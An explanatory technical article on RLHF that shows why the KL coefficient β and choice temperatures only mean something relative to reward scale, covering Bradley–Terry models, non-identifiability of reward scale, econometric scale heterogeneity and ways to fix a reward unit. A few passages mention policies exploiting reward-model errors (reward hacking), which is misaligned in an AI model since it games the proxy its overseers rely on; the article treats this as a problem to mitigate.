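# Reward scale and the KL coefficient: why a temperature means something only relative to the scale of the reward

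## The reward, the temperature and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. Developers ask people which of several responses they prefer, fit a scoring rule to the answers, and train the model to write responses that earn a high score, called the reward. They also penalize the model for drifting away from the model they started with, and a coefficient, usually written β, sets the strength of that penalty.

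Many authors call the KL coefficient β a temperature, a term from physics, where a cold system settles into its few lowest-energy states and spreads over more states as it heats up. A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. A β of 0.1 is a heavy penalty if rewards differ by hundredths from one response to the next, but hardly a penalty if they differ by hundreds.

### Choosing with noise

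People don't always choose the option with the highest reward. The usual way to model this is the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing option i is proportional to exp(r_i/τ). Here r_i is the reward of option i and τ is the choice temperature, a noise level in the same unit as the reward. As τ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, and as τ grows, all options become equally likely. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and finds that it underlies exploration strategies, models of human behavior and RLHF.

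The exponential form follows from two assumptions. The first is that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, regardless of what other options are available. The second is that better options get higher probabilities. If ψ(d) is the ratio for a difference d, then for three options a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). Given the second assumption, the only functions that satisfy this are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(d/τ) with τ positive. Pitis traces the argument to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. The assumptions do not favor any particular value of the temperature τ. The first assumption is shaky for options that resemble each other, since a near-copy of a response should take probability mostly from the response it copies.

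With two options the softmax becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = sigmoid((r_A − r_B)/τ), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the older form of the model, in which each item has a positive strength p and A beats B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r gives the sigmoid with τ = 1. At that temperature, A wins 73% of the time with a reward gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3.

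A reward model is a network that learns such rewards from comparisons. In the common design, which Lambert describes, developers add a small linear layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's final internal state into one number for a prompt and response together. Developers train the reward model by minimizing −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the recorded choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people pick the best of four continuations and used the four-way softmax instead.

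Neither loss contains τ, and the labelers' choices depend only on r/τ, so the labelers' noise affects the size of the reward gaps the network learns. Two groups of labelers with the same tastes but different levels of care would produce reward models with different scales. Some training runs take the reward from an automatic check instead of a reward model, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In that case, the programmer chooses the scale.

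### The penalized objective and its optimum

A policy, written π, gives a probability π(y) to every response y that the model could write to a given prompt. The reference policy π_ref is the model at the start of this stage, often one that has already learned from demonstrations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

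It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and the reward's unit appears nowhere in it. Training aims for the policy that maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

the average reward of the policy's own responses minus the penalty. Since the first term is in reward units and the KL divergence is in nats, β has to be a price in reward units per nat.

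The penalty is needed because the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues used their penalty to keep some randomness in the policy, to keep it in the region where the reward model is valid, and, in their tasks on writing style, to preserve coherence and topicality, which the labelers were not judging. In practice, the program computes the penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) as β times the gap between the two models' log-probabilities, and adds the reward at the end of the response. These gaps sum to the log-ratio for the whole response, so the objective is the same as the one above.

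This objective has an exact solution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximizing under a constraint. Fix one prompt. The constraint is that the probabilities π(y) sum to one, so attach a multiplier λ to it and differentiate with respect to the probability of a single response. Setting the derivative to zero gives

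r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) − λ = 0.

Solve for the logarithm and exponentiate:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−(λ + β)/β).

The last factor is the same for every response, and its only job is to make the probabilities sum to one. Call it 1/Z. The best policy is then

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The optimal policy π_opt is unique because the objective is strictly concave. Uniqueness also follows from writing the objective in terms of π_opt, which gives β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_opt) for any policy π. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π is π_opt. Each nat of KL divergence from π_opt therefore lowers the objective by β units of reward.

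The derivation requires β to be positive, rewards to have an upper bound, and the reference policy to give nonzero probability to every response the new policy might use. In practice, the last condition means that training reweights responses the reference policy can already produce, and a response with reference probability zero stays at zero however high its reward.

For any two responses the normalizer Z drops out:

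log(π_opt(A)/π_opt(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r_A − r_B)/β.

The optimal policy shifts the log-odds between two responses by the reward gap divided by β, measured in nats. When the reference policy favors neither response, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula with β in place of τ, which explains much of the shared vocabulary.

### The scaling rule

Multiplying every reward and the KL coefficient β by the same positive constant c changes the objective to c·E[r] − c·β·KL. This is c times the old objective, so the ranking of policies and the optimum stay the same. Multiplying only the rewards by c changes the objective to c·(E[r] − (β/c)·KL), which has the same optimum as keeping the original rewards and dividing β by c.

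Take a prompt with two possible responses, which the reference policy makes equally likely.

| Rewards | β | Reward gap ÷ β | Better response at the optimum | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 2 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.5 | 20 | all but 2 in a billion | 0.69 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.05 | 20 | all but 2 in a billion | 0.69 |

The first optimum stops at 88%, even though one response is plainly better, because going further would add more KL penalty than reward. Staying at the reference policy scores 0.5, the average reward, with no penalty. Always giving the better response scores 1 minus 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.65. The 88% policy scores about 0.72. In the second row, all three scores are ten times larger, so their order is the same. In the third row, the rewards are larger but the penalty per nat is unchanged, so the optimal policy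 gives the better response almost every time.

The rule has long been known in reinforcement learning for control. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) maximize reward plus α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Over n options, entropy equals log n minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so their objective is the KL-penalized objective with a uniform reference policy. They drop α from their equations because "it can always be subsumed into the reward" by rescaling.

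They also varied the reward scale on a simulated walking robot. With small rewards, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward signal. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions for lack of exploration. Getting stuck is a result of the learning process and does not follow from the formula for the optimum. The best scale differed from task to task, and they found that it was the only setting that needed tuning. Liu, Gu and Liu (2020), in *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization*, state that the ratio of temperature to reward scale determines the extent of exploration.

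The effective ratio can also change while both numbers stay fixed. Some developers reset the reference policy during a run, replacing it with the current policy. Each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds, each run to its optimum, the policy is proportional to the original reference times exp(k·r/β). That is also the optimum for a coefficient of β/k with the original reference, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference and lowering β matched on the reward model's score, but resetting scored significantly higher on the true reward. The formula cannot explain this difference, and the paper looks for the cause in the dynamics of optimization.

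### A constant added to every reward

If we add 100 to both rewards in the first row of the table, making them 101 and 100, and keep β at 0.5, the better response still gets 88%. The extra factor exp(100/0.5) appears in the numerator and in every term of Z, so it cancels. Lambert notes that adding a constant to every score also leaves the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities unchanged.

A shift in the reward requires no change in β, and it can differ between prompts because each prompt has its own Z. By contrast, rescaling the reward does require a change in β, and a single β can compensate only if the scale factor is the same for every prompt. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on coding prompts as on poetry prompts, a shared β acts on the coding prompts like a coefficient half as large. A shift must still be the same for every response to a given prompt. A length bonus varies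 between responses, so it changes the optimum.

### Three things called temperature

The choice temperature τ measures how noisily a person, or simulated person, picks among options, while the KL coefficient β is the training objective's penalty for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. Both are in reward units, so they mean something only relative to the scale of the reward.

Notation varies between papers, which makes the temperature and the KL coefficient easy to confuse. Fan calls the KL coefficient β a temperature, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) writes the KL coefficient as τ, and Pitis uses β for the inverse of a temperature. A large β means a sharp policy in Pitis's notation, but a policy that stays near its starting point in RLHF.

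The sampling temperature T, the setting familiar to users of language models, applies when the model generates text. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Sampling at temperature T, as *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) defines it, divides the logits by T before the softmax turns them into probabilities. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting distribution maximizes the expected logit plus T times the entropy. So T is an entropy coefficient too, with logits in place of rewards. T and β differ most visibly at high values, where a high T makes the next token nearly a uniform draw from the vocabulary and produces gibberish, whereas a high β keeps the policy close to the reference model, which writes good sentences.

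Could a developer who trained with too large a β make up for it by sampling at a lower T? Consider first a model whose possible responses are single tokens. Sampling at T raises each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes. Applied to the optimum, this gives

π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y)/(β·T)), up to normalization,

whereas retraining with coefficient β·T would have given

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/(β·T)), up to normalization.

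The reward enters both in the same way, but the lower temperature also sharpens the reference policy. The two agree only if the reference policy is uniform over the responses it can give.

Lowering β and lowering the sampling temperature can move the probabilities in opposite directions. Suppose the reference policy gives the better response 10% and the worse one 90%, with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 0.5. At the optimum, the better response has 45%. Halving β to 0.25 raises it to 86%. Sampling the original optimum at T = 0.5 lowers it to 40%, because a temperature below 1 favors the more probable response, which is still the worse one. If the reference policy gave each response 50%, both changes would give the better response 98%.

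One correct way to change β after training uses both the trained model and the reference model. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) add λ times the trained model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, and sample from the softmax of the sum. This approximates, token by token, a model trained with coefficient β/λ. To halve β, they set λ = 2, which doubles the trained logits and subtracts the reference logits once. The subtraction removes the extra copy of the reference logits that plain temperature scaling leaves in. The method doubles decoding time and memory.

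A developer can also apply the sampling temperature before training. Ziegler and colleagues divided the initial model's logits by T (0.7 in their style tasks), then trained and sampled at temperature 1. This sharpens the reference policy but does not change the factor exp(r/β). Two runs with the same reward and the same β can therefore have different optima if only one of them rescales the initial logits.

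For responses of more than one token, raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power is different from doing so at each token. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that the gap depends on how spread out the continuations of each token are. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 40%, followed by only one possible continuation, or *b* with probability 60%, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations. Squaring the probabilities at each token, which corresponds to T = 0.5, lowers the probability of *a* to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses raises it to 82%, because each response that begins with *b* had a probability of only 6%.

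Sharpening fits the KL framework when it is applied to whole responses rather than token by token. Tomihari and Sato show that raising a model's response probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β gives exactly the optimum of KL-penalized training when the reward is the model's own log-probability. Squaring the probabilities corresponds to β = 1 with that reward. The reward doesn't depend on labelers' preferences, but sharpening can still help where likely answers tend to be right. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 51% correctly under ordinary sampling, 68% with per-token temperature 0.25, and 71% with an approximation to whole-response sharpening at the matching power of 4.

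## Working out what choice data can and cannot determine

Choices depend only on r/τ, the ratio of the rewards to the choice temperature, so even a large record of choices can determine only that ratio, not r and τ separately.

### Why more data do not help

Suppose a record lists which option people picked from each of many sets. The likelihood is the probability that the softmax rule assigns to the whole record,

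L(r, τ) = Π [exp(r_chosen/τ) / Σ exp(r_j/τ)],

where the product runs over the choices and each sum runs over the options on offer in that choice. Rewards enter the formula only as r/τ. Multiplying every reward and τ by the same positive constant c therefore leaves every factor unchanged, so L(c·r, c·τ) = L(r, τ). If one combination of rewards and temperature fits the record best, every combination (c·r, c·τ) fits it equally well. On a plot with reward scale on one axis and temperature on the other, the best fits form a straight line from the origin.

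A longer record of choices narrows down r/τ, and with it the slope of the line, but all points on the line fit the record equally well, however long it is. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable because different values predict the same data. Asking people the same question twice doesn't separate r from τ either. If a labeler prefers A with probability 73% and answers independently each time, the two answers will disagree 39% of the time, whether the labeler is careful about a small difference or careless about a large one.

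Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) face the same problem in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, where they infer the payoffs of a two-player game from how people play it. A rational player in a low-stakes game behaves the same way as an erratic player in a high-stakes one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this equivalence to simulate careless labelers. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every reward gap. Both halve the log-odds of a correct judgment, so if labelers judged a pair correctly 90% of the time, their odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%.

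Apart from the scale, choices leave only an additive constant open. If (r, τ) and (r′, τ′) predict the same choices, they must agree on the log-odds of every pair, so

(r_A − r_B)/τ = (r′_A − r′_B)/τ′.

Every gap in r′ is then τ′/τ times the corresponding gap in r. This holds only if comparisons link all the options. If nobody compares a poem with a program, the poems and the programs each have their own additive constant. For estimates from a finite record, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition that the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. A response that wins all its comparisons violates this condition, and its estimated lead then grows toward infinity as the fit improves.

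### The noise as a unit of measurement

Economists derive the softmax differently, from a random utility model, which shows where the unit comes from. Heiss (2002) explains in *Structural choice analysis with nested logit models* that each option in such a model has a utility r_i + ε_i, and the person picks the option with the highest utility. The noise term ε_i covers everything that affects the choice but that the researcher cannot observe. Multiplying all the utilities, noise included, by a positive constant doesn't change which one is highest, so the choices stay the same.

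The softmax follows if the noise terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, for which the probability that ε is below x is exp(−exp(−x/τ)). To see why, define w_i = exp(−(r_i + ε_i)/τ). The option with the highest utility has the smallest w. Substituting the Gumbel formula gives

P(w_i > t) = exp(−t·exp(r_i/τ)).

This is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that occurs at the constant rate exp(r_i/τ). Among several such independent events, the chance that a particular one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the softmax rule. Pitis cites a converse that Yellott proved in 1977. With three or more options and independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise makes the ratio of two options' probabilities independent of the other options.

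The standard deviation of Gumbel noise is πτ/√6, or about 1.28τ, so r/τ is the reward divided by the noise's standard deviation, up to a constant factor. Most software sets τ to 1, which gives the noise a variance of π²/6, and Heiss notes that this implicitly sets the scale of the utilities. Other models set the noise variance to 1. The SAS manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* warns that logit coefficients are therefore larger by a factor of about √1.6. Two programs can thus report coefficients of 1.28 and 1 for the same preference.

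Even two models of the same choices can measure utility in different units. Heiss studied 210 travelers who chose between car, train, bus and plane for trips between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. The coefficient on an extra hour of travel by land was −0.60 in a standard logit model and −1.30 in a nested logit model, which lets similar options share some of their noise. The coefficients differ because the models scale utility differently, not because the travelers disliked the extra hour more in the second analysis. Heiss advises comparing ratios of coefficients, or predicted effects on choice probabilities, instead of the coefficients.

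Choices do not reveal the absolute size of the noise, but Bierlaire stresses in *Note on the scale parameter* that a scale parameter the data cannot identify still exists, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a new context. If labelers get tired, for instance, their choices may become noisier while their tastes stay the same. A model fitted to their morning choices would then overstate how reliably they pick the better response in the afternoon.

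### An example with three responses

Suppose labelers prefer response A to B in 73% of comparisons, and B to C in 88%. The log-odds are about 1 and 2. Setting the reward of C to zero, which we may do because of the additive constant, leaves a choice of scale:

| τ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
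| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 95% |

In all three rows, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. The size of both gaps varies by a factor of 100 across the rows, and no further comparison of these responses could show which row is correct. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the estimated ratio of 2 has a standard error of about 0.5. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.05, but the extra data does nothing to determine τ.

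Comparing A directly with C tests whether the softmax model with a single temperature fits these labelers. If it does, the log-odds should add up to 3, so A should win 95% of the time. If A won only 85%, the model would be wrong for these labelers. None of the rows would fit, and changing τ would not help because it scales all three log-odds by the same factor.

It can be wrong if labelers pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the log-odds then generally fail to add up around such a triangle, so no single reward fits them exactly. Allowing a different level of attention for each comparison restores the fit, but then the data no longer determine even the ratio of the gaps. For example, the underlying gaps could be equal if labelers gave the comparison of A and B half the attention they gave B and C. The paper proves that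 reward, attention and default leanings cannot be told apart without further restrictions. The ratio of 2 in the table therefore depends on the assumption that τ is the same for every pair.

Even when the log-odds add up, the fitted reward may not be what people would want on reflection. For example, a consistent bias toward concise answers or familiar formats acts exactly like a reward, so it passes the triangle test.

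### Theorems that seem to recover the scale

Some theorems in reward learning show that behavior determines a reward up to certain ambiguities, which do not include its scale. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove several of these in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, for agents that move between states and collect a reward for each transition. One theorem concerns a Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(A/τ), where A is the action's advantage. The advantage is the action's long-run value minus that of the best available action, assuming the best possible behavior afterward in both cases.

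They prove that this agent's policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function of the state. The discounted additions cancel along a path except at its ends. The second, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Doubling every reward is generally not a combination of these changes, so the theorem appears to determine the scale.

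It does so because it takes the inverse temperature 1/τ as given. The best action has an advantage of zero, so the log of an action's probability relative to the best action's is A/τ. Multiplying this by a known τ gives A, which determines the reward up to the two changes. If τ is unknown, the scale of A can't be determined, because doubling both A and τ leaves the policy unchanged.

They also prove that, given the inverse temperature, noisy comparisons between all possible fragments of behavior determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including the additive constant. The constant comes from comparisons with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero by definition. The unit again comes from the given inverse temperature. In their theorem on choices between lotteries over outcomes, the choice rule has no noise and so no temperature, and the data cannot detect whether the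 reward has been multiplied by a positive constant.

Noise also makes the relative sizes of reward gaps measurable. If labelers always preferred A to B and B to C, their choices would reveal the order of the three responses but not whether one gap was twice the other. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than noiseless ones, although the extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

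Results that determine rewards "up to a shift" also fix the unit by assumption. *ResponseRank* reports that the Bradley–Terry model determines utilities up to an additive constant, but this is for the version with τ set to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explicitly assumes, among other conditions, that the logistic noise has a scale of 1 when it derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general model with uncertain rewards.

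*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses "identifiable" in a weaker sense. It calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited data would allow someone to infer a reward that is behaviorally equivalent to the true one. Multiplying a reward by ten gives an equivalent reward for an agent that simply maximizes its total reward, but not for a policy trained with a fixed KL coefficient β.

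Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that assuming the wrong temperature for a Boltzmann-rational agent only multiplies the recovered reward by a positive constant, so the reward still ranks all policies correctly. By their standard, this is the only mistake about the agent's behavior to which the Boltzmann model is robust, and a wrong discount factor can even change which policies are best. But a wrong temperature still matters when a developer trains on the recovered reward with a KL penalty. If the developer assumed twice the true temperature, the rewards are twice as large, so a given β restrains the policy half as much.

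### What two groups of labelers can show

Choices from a second group of labelers can determine the ratio of the two groups' temperatures if both groups share a reward. Suppose the second group prefers A to B in 62% of comparisons and B to C in 73%. Its log-odds are about 0.5 and 1, half of the first group's, so its temperature must be twice as high. The choices still don't determine either temperature on its own, because multiplying the rewards and both temperatures by ten would leave the preference rates unchanged.

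The assumption that the two groups share the same rewards is partly testable. If it holds, the second group's log-odds should be the same multiple of the first group's for every pair. If the second group preferred A to B in 62% of comparisons but B to C in 88%, its log-odds would be 0.5 and 2, and no ratio of temperatures could reconcile the groups. The test needs at least two independent reward gaps, because a ratio of temperatures can account for any difference in the strength of preference on a single pair. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out a two-step procedure for consumer surveys and similar data. The analyst first checks whether one set of rewards fits both sources when their temperatures may differ, and only then tests whether the temperatures are equal.

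Passing the first step does not prove that the groups share a reward. The second group may be just as careful as the first but see half as much difference between any two responses. Choice data cannot distinguish this from the second group having the same reward but being twice as noisy, because both give the same choice probabilities.

### Differences in noise and differences in taste

The attribution becomes harder when people may differ in their tastes as well as in how noisy their choices are. Researchers on travel and consumer choice call differences in noise between people *scale heterogeneity* and differences in what they value *taste heterogeneity*. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) describes the view that much of the apparent variation in taste is a pure scale effect. On this view, all of a person's weights, such as those on price and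 speed, rise or fall together because some people choose more randomly than others. The paper builds a model that includes scale-only variation and taste variation as special cases, and compares the models on ten data sets.

The main objection comes from Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* They accept that people may differ in noise but deny that random coefficients models can separate those differences from differences in taste. If a person has taste weights v and temperature τ, choices reveal only v/τ. A standard model already lets v/τ vary between people and lets its components be correlated. More noise shrinks every component toward zero, so differences in noise appear in this model as correlation between the components. Splitting v/τ into random taste weights and a random noise level lets the distribution of v/τ take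 more shapes, and the model may fit better for that reason alone.

They illustrate the point with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between routes that differed in travel time and cost. When the weights had correlated normal distributions, adding a random noise level raised the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter, which looks like strong evidence that people differ in noise. When they gave both the weights and the noise level lognormal distributions, the gain fell to less than 3, and they attribute this remaining gain to simulation error. The product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal, so the random noise level could no longer change the shape of the distribution.

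Attributing all variation between people to noise can also distort the ratios that choices do determine. When Hess and Rose moved from a model with no variation between people to one in which only the noise varied, the estimated value of an hour of travel time fell from 37.91 to 8.65 Danish kroner. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, explain more generally that if a model treats noise as the only source of correlation between weights, its noise estimate also includes the effects of every other source. For example, people who dislike both delay and expense would appear to choose with unusual care.

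The algebra supports Hess and his co-authors' view that a better fit does not prove that people differ in how noisy their choices are. According to Hess and Rose, Fiebig and colleagues concede that their model can be interpreted as just having more flexible distributions. Determining how much of the variation is noise takes information from outside the choices. Hess and Rose suggest linking the noise to measured characteristics of the person or the task, or adding a separate set of measurements that depends on the same noise level. They also mention utility functions that are not linear in the weights, since these can break the exact trade-off between weights and noise. They warn that even then, the estimate may pick up something other than noise. For RLHF, this means that a labeler whose choices imply small reward gaps could be careless or could see little difference between the responses.

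### What can supply the unit

Money is the most familiar outside unit. Suppose people choose between options that come with payments, and each extra dollar raises an option's log-odds by 0.5. Then τ is 2 dollars, and two options with log-odds of 1 between them differ in value by 2 dollars. Heiss notes that researchers often use the coefficient on price to express utility in dollars. These dollar values allow comparisons between people only if a dollar is worth the same to each of them. Hess and Rose point out that the price coefficient is a product of a person's sensitivity to cost and the scale of their noise.

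A developer can also build a unit into the comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies scores of the form (r_A − r_B − m_AB)/q, where m is a fixed margin in reward units and q is an unknown scale. Without margins, multiplying the rewards and q by the same constant leaves every score unchanged. With margins, adding the scores for A against B and B against C, and subtracting the score for A against C, cancels the rewards and leaves

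−(m_AB + m_BC − m_AC)/q.

If all three margins are 1, this equals −1/q and so determines q. This holds only if q is the same for all comparisons on a prompt. The unit comes from the margins, which someone had to choose in reward units beforehand.

Other methods restrict the rewards directly. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a user cares about each of several qualities in a text, and require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. Larger weights can then no longer offset a larger τ, so τ has a meaning relative to that sum and to how they normalize the differences between texts. They test the accuracy of their uncertainty intervals on the weights divided by τ, the combination that choices inform. In simulations that followed their model and prior, the nominal 90% intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time with 10 or 25 comparisons.

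Virk and colleagues instead assume that the vector of reward parameters has a known length. They show that if the assumed length is wrong, the estimated temperature is off by the same factor. In their simulation, the true length was 5 and the true temperature was 2. Assuming a length of 0.5 gave a temperature of 0.2, and assuming 50 gave a temperature of 20. The estimated direction of the vector, which captures the relative importance of its components, stayed accurate throughout. An estimate of how rational people are from a method like this is therefore only as accurate as the assumed reward scale.

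A bound on the rewards usually gives a bound on the temperature. In the example with three responses, the log-odds between A and C are 3. If we know that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then τ is at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only if A's reward is 1 and C's is 0. Normalizing a reward model's scores to a standard spread also fixes a unit, but the developer chooses that unit, and it gives no information about the labelers' noise.

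Bayesian methods can produce a definite temperature without any of these constraints, because they combine the likelihood with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed beforehand. Write u for the rewards divided by τ. The likelihood depends only on u, so Bayes's rule gives

p(τ | u, data) = p(τ | u).

Once we know u, the choices add nothing to what the prior implies about τ. The posterior for τ can still be much narrower than its prior, so it is easy to mistake the prior's contribution for something learned from the choices.

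Suppose an analyst believes that the gap in reward between two responses is either 1 or 2, that the temperature τ is either 1 or 2, and that all four combinations are equally likely. If labelers prefer the better response 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, and the two temperatures remain equally likely. If they prefer it 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, which fits only a gap of 2 with τ = 1. The labelers' choices establish only that the gap is twice the temperature. The analyst can be certain that τ is 1 because the prior ruled out a gap of 4, which would fit the same choices with τ = 2.

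## Fixing the unit of the reward

Choice data do not determine the scale of the reward, so a developer has to choose a unit before a value of β means anything. No unit is more correct than another, but some are easier to measure, and they change in response to different events.

### One set of scores in several units

Suppose a reward model gives raw scores of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 to five responses to one prompt, and the reference policy is equally likely to write each response. The table shows these scores in four common units and in Elo points. Each column has a different zero point, but this doesn't affect training.

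| Response | Raw score | Log-odds (nats) | Standard deviations | Anchor gaps | Cents | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 30 | 261 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20 | 174 |
| C | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 15 | 130 |
| D | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 87 |
| E | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| *One raw point* | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 43 |

**Preference log-odds.** Suppose labelers pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the raw scores differ by 4 points. Four raw points then equal one nat of log-odds, and dividing the scores by 4 gives the unit in which τ = 1. This unit suits a developer who wants to interpret β in terms of people's preferences. It changes if the labelers become more careful, and it fails on pairs where they are unanimous, because the log-odds are then infinite.

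**Standard deviations under the reference policy.** The five scores average 4, and their squared distances from 4 also average 4, so the reward spread s is 2 raw points. Measuring s is convenient when tuning a run because it takes only samples and scores, with no new labels. However, s changes whenever the reference policy does, and it does not measure whether the differences matter to anyone. If the responses are all nearly equivalent, labelers may not notice a difference of a full standard deviation.

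**The gap between two anchors.** A developer can choose two fixed responses, such as an expert's answer and a stock refusal, and define the gap between their scores as 1. If the reward model scores them 9 and −1, one unit is 10 raw points. The same anchors work with any reward model or policy, so this unit is useful for comparing successive reward models. An error in either anchor's score distorts the unit, but averaging the gap over anchor pairs for many prompts reduces that risk.

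The reward can be measured in an outside unit, such as money. If 4 raw points shift the log-odds by 1, and comparisons with payments show that 20 cents does the same, then a raw point is worth 5 cents. Money is useful when a developer has to weigh the reward against a real cost, such as computing time. An automatic check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one already has a unit, one correct answer, and suits tasks where correctness is the whole goal.

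The unit of Elo chess ratings is arbitrary. By convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one nat is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. If the convention were 40 points instead, the ratings would predict the same results. But a β of 0.1 in log-odds units corresponds to a β of about 17 in Elo points, so a developer who switched to Elo points and left β at 0.1 would have almost no KL penalty.

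### Why raw scores have no stable unit

The Bradley–Terry loss would set the unit of the reward by itself if comparisons were unlimited and the network were flexible enough, because the score gaps would then equal the labelers' log-odds. In practice, several features of training stretch or shrink the gaps while leaving the ranking of responses mostly or entirely intact.

One is the length of training. Most pairs have only one label. Once the network scores the preferred response higher, widening the gap between the two scores keeps lowering the loss, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. A network that ranks every training pair as labelled can therefore lower the loss by scaling up all its scores, so extra passes over the data tend to spread the scores further apart. Ziegler and colleagues made a single pass, to avoid overfitting.

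Regularization usually shrinks the reward gaps. Label smoothing, for instance, lowers the target probability that the chosen response is better from 100% to a value such as 95%. The loss for a pair is then lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, whereas with a target of 100% it keeps falling as the gap grows.

Label noise also shrinks reward gaps, but unevenly. If labelers press the wrong button 10% of the time, a preference of 90% appears in the data as 82%, and the fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5. A preference of 73% appears as 68%, and the gap falls from 1 to 0.77. The order stays the same, but the larger gap shrinks by 31% and the smaller one by 22%.

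Some developers also add a margin to the loss. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) describes a version in which the margin m is the difference between the two responses' ratings and the loss is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m). With a constant margin of 1, the best gap for a pair with a 73% preference rises from 1 to 1.65. Another version multiplies the loss for each pair by m. If the weight is the same whichever response wins, the best gap for that pair does not change, but a network that cannot fit every pair will fit the heavily weighted ones more closely.

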